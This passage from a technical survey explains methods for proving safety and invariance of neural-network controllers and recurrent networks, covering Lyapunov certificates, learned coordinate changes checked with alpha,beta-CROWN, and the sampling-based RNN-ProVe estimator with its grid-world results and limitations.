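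Detailleur and colleagues also prove that the method covers recurrent equilibrium networks. In these networks, the neurons' outputs can feed back into their own pre-activations within the same step:

v = Cx + Fφ(v) + Eu.

With F = 0, this is the pre-activation of the usual network equation. For other F, the equation must have exactly one solution, which is guaranteed if φ never decreases and has slope at most 1, and some positive diagonal matrix Λ makes 2Λ − ΛF − FᵀΛ positive definite. The proof then adds the controller's hidden state to the plant's state. The remaining controller has no memory, so the existing method can handle it.

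The two examples in the paper are small, and neither controller has a recurrent hidden state. In one, a controlled mass on a spring, the network formulation has five neurons, and a fourth-degree Lyapunov function proves that every trajectory converges. In the other, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons imitates a predictive controller for an unstable plant. Seven rounds of optimisation enlarged the proven region until the solver could not enlarge it further at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The final region has a smaller volume than the set of states from which the original controller can plan, but it includes some states outside that set.

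The amount of computation rises steeply with the degree. To cover all polynomials of degree six, the matrix Q needs 286 rows in 10 variables and 176,851 in 100 variables, while quadratic forms in 100 variables need only 100. The predictive-control example used only some of the possible terms, which reduces the computation but may miss a proof. The method also assumes that no outside input disturbs the system, so its sets don't directly replace the ellipsoids for bounded inputs.

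### Boxes in learned coordinates

Changing the coordinates is another way to obtain a curved set. If each state x in the rotating network moves along its ray from the origin to x·‖x‖₂/‖x‖∞, where ‖x‖₂ is the usual length and ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate, the disc becomes a square. This square is invariant in the new coordinates, although no square of that size is invariant in the old ones.

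Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train an invertible neural network T to find such a change of coordinates. They first fix a cube in the new coordinates. Training then adjusts T so that trajectories from the cube stay inside it for three steps, and it concentrates on the starting points that perform worst. A separate proof follows, in which the verifier α,β-CROWN checks that

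T(f(T⁻¹(z)))

lies in the cube for every z in the cube, where f is one step of the original system. If it does, f maps the curved set T⁻¹(cube) into itself. A badly trained T can make the check fail but can't make a false claim pass.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 45 controlled systems: 20 pendulums with two state variables each, 20 poles balanced on carts with four, and 5 vertical-takeoff aircraft with six. The method found an invariant set for every system. A comparison method found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller during the search, and they kept the controller fixed.

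For the pendulums, the estimated areas of the sets were between 52 and 73 per cent of the area that experts had asked for. For the aircraft, the volumes were only 0.016 to 0.025 per cent of the target, although most of the widths were more than half the requested ones. Going by the median values, the aircraft sets fill only about 0.3 per cent of the boxes around them, so they are thin and strongly tilted or curved.

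All 45 controllers are memoryless, so the sets contain only plant states. For a recurrent controller, the sets would also have to include the hidden state, which adds a dimension for each memory unit. The invariance check also has no term for outside inputs. It covers only the sampling instants, so a safety proof for a physical plant has to enlarge the set by a bound on the motion between samples.

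### Hidden states that no history produces

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that sets such as boxes contain combinations of neuron values that no history of interactions can produce. If a network behaves badly only in these spurious states, the verifier reports a failure that can't happen.

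Spurious states can come from the shape of the set or from the assumptions about the inputs. An ellipsoid reduces the first problem because it can represent linear relations between neurons. Suppose that two neurons always compute the same value,

x₁⁺ = x₂⁺ = tanh(0.25(x₁ + x₂) + u),  |u| ≤ 0.1.

The box |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 0.2 is invariant but allows the neurons to differ by up to 0.4. If S has the rows (0.04 + ε, 0.04) and (0.04, 0.04 + ε), then E(S) is invariant for every ε > 0, and on it the neurons differ by at most √(2ε), which can be made arbitrarily small. But because ellipsoids are convex, a single ellipsoid that contains both resting states of the one-bit memory can't exclude the states between them.

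The second problem remains even if the reachable set is exact. Most proofs in this subject allow any sequence of inputs within the limits, while an agent's observations depend on its surroundings and its own earlier actions. For example, an agent in a corridor never sees a wall ahead at one step and open space in the same place at the next, but a box of allowed observations includes that sequence. If a model of the surroundings is available, including it in the loop removes these sequences. The hybrid-zonotope method does this with a model of the plant.

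Spurious states, which are in the set but unreachable, never invalidate a successful safety proof, because the set still contains every reachable state and no unsafe ones. They matter when the proof fails, because it is then unclear whether the network can reach the unsafe states in the set.

Marzari and Marchesini replace the yes-or-no question with an estimate of the share of the feasible set that leads to a bad action. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so their tool, RNN-ProVe, estimates it by sampling. The tool records the hidden states that occur while the agent trains and uses them to train a classifier that recognises feasible hidden states for each situation. It then draws hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects and counts the bad actions among the rest.

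Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of samples. To be within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, this is 10,368 samples. The total error margin also includes the classifier's measured error and the uncertainty of that measurement.

In one set of experiments, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles and sees only the neighbouring cells. The bad action is one that leads to a collision. The table gives the average share of hidden states that lead to such an action, estimated from a million random draws.

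| Grid | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Reference calculation | Time for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% | 223 s |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% | 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | none | over 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, ignoring feasibility overstates the share by a factor of about 17, which supports the objection. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. The reference calculation on the 8 × 8 grid used the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so the agreement between them tests the sampling but not the classifier.

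The classifier doesn't remove every spurious state. With finitely many observations and a fixed initial state, the agent can produce only countably many hidden states. These have no volume, so a random draw from the whole space would almost never hit one, yet the classifier accepted about one draw in eight. The percentages therefore describe regions around recorded states. They weight every part of these regions equally, however often the agent visits it, so 1.42 per cent isn't the rate at which collisions would occur.

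The classifier can also reject a hidden state that occurs only after deployment, so the estimate misses any failure there. Drawing more samples takes little compute but doesn't correct this. On the 16 × 16 grid the stated error margin is 2.61 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.79 per cent is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to more than 3 per cent. An ellipsoid that passes the three checks rules out failures for every allowed input sequence. If it fails them, the checks don't show how common failures are. Sampling gives some indication of this, and it can also find candidate bad states, which a search for a real input history can confirm or dismiss.
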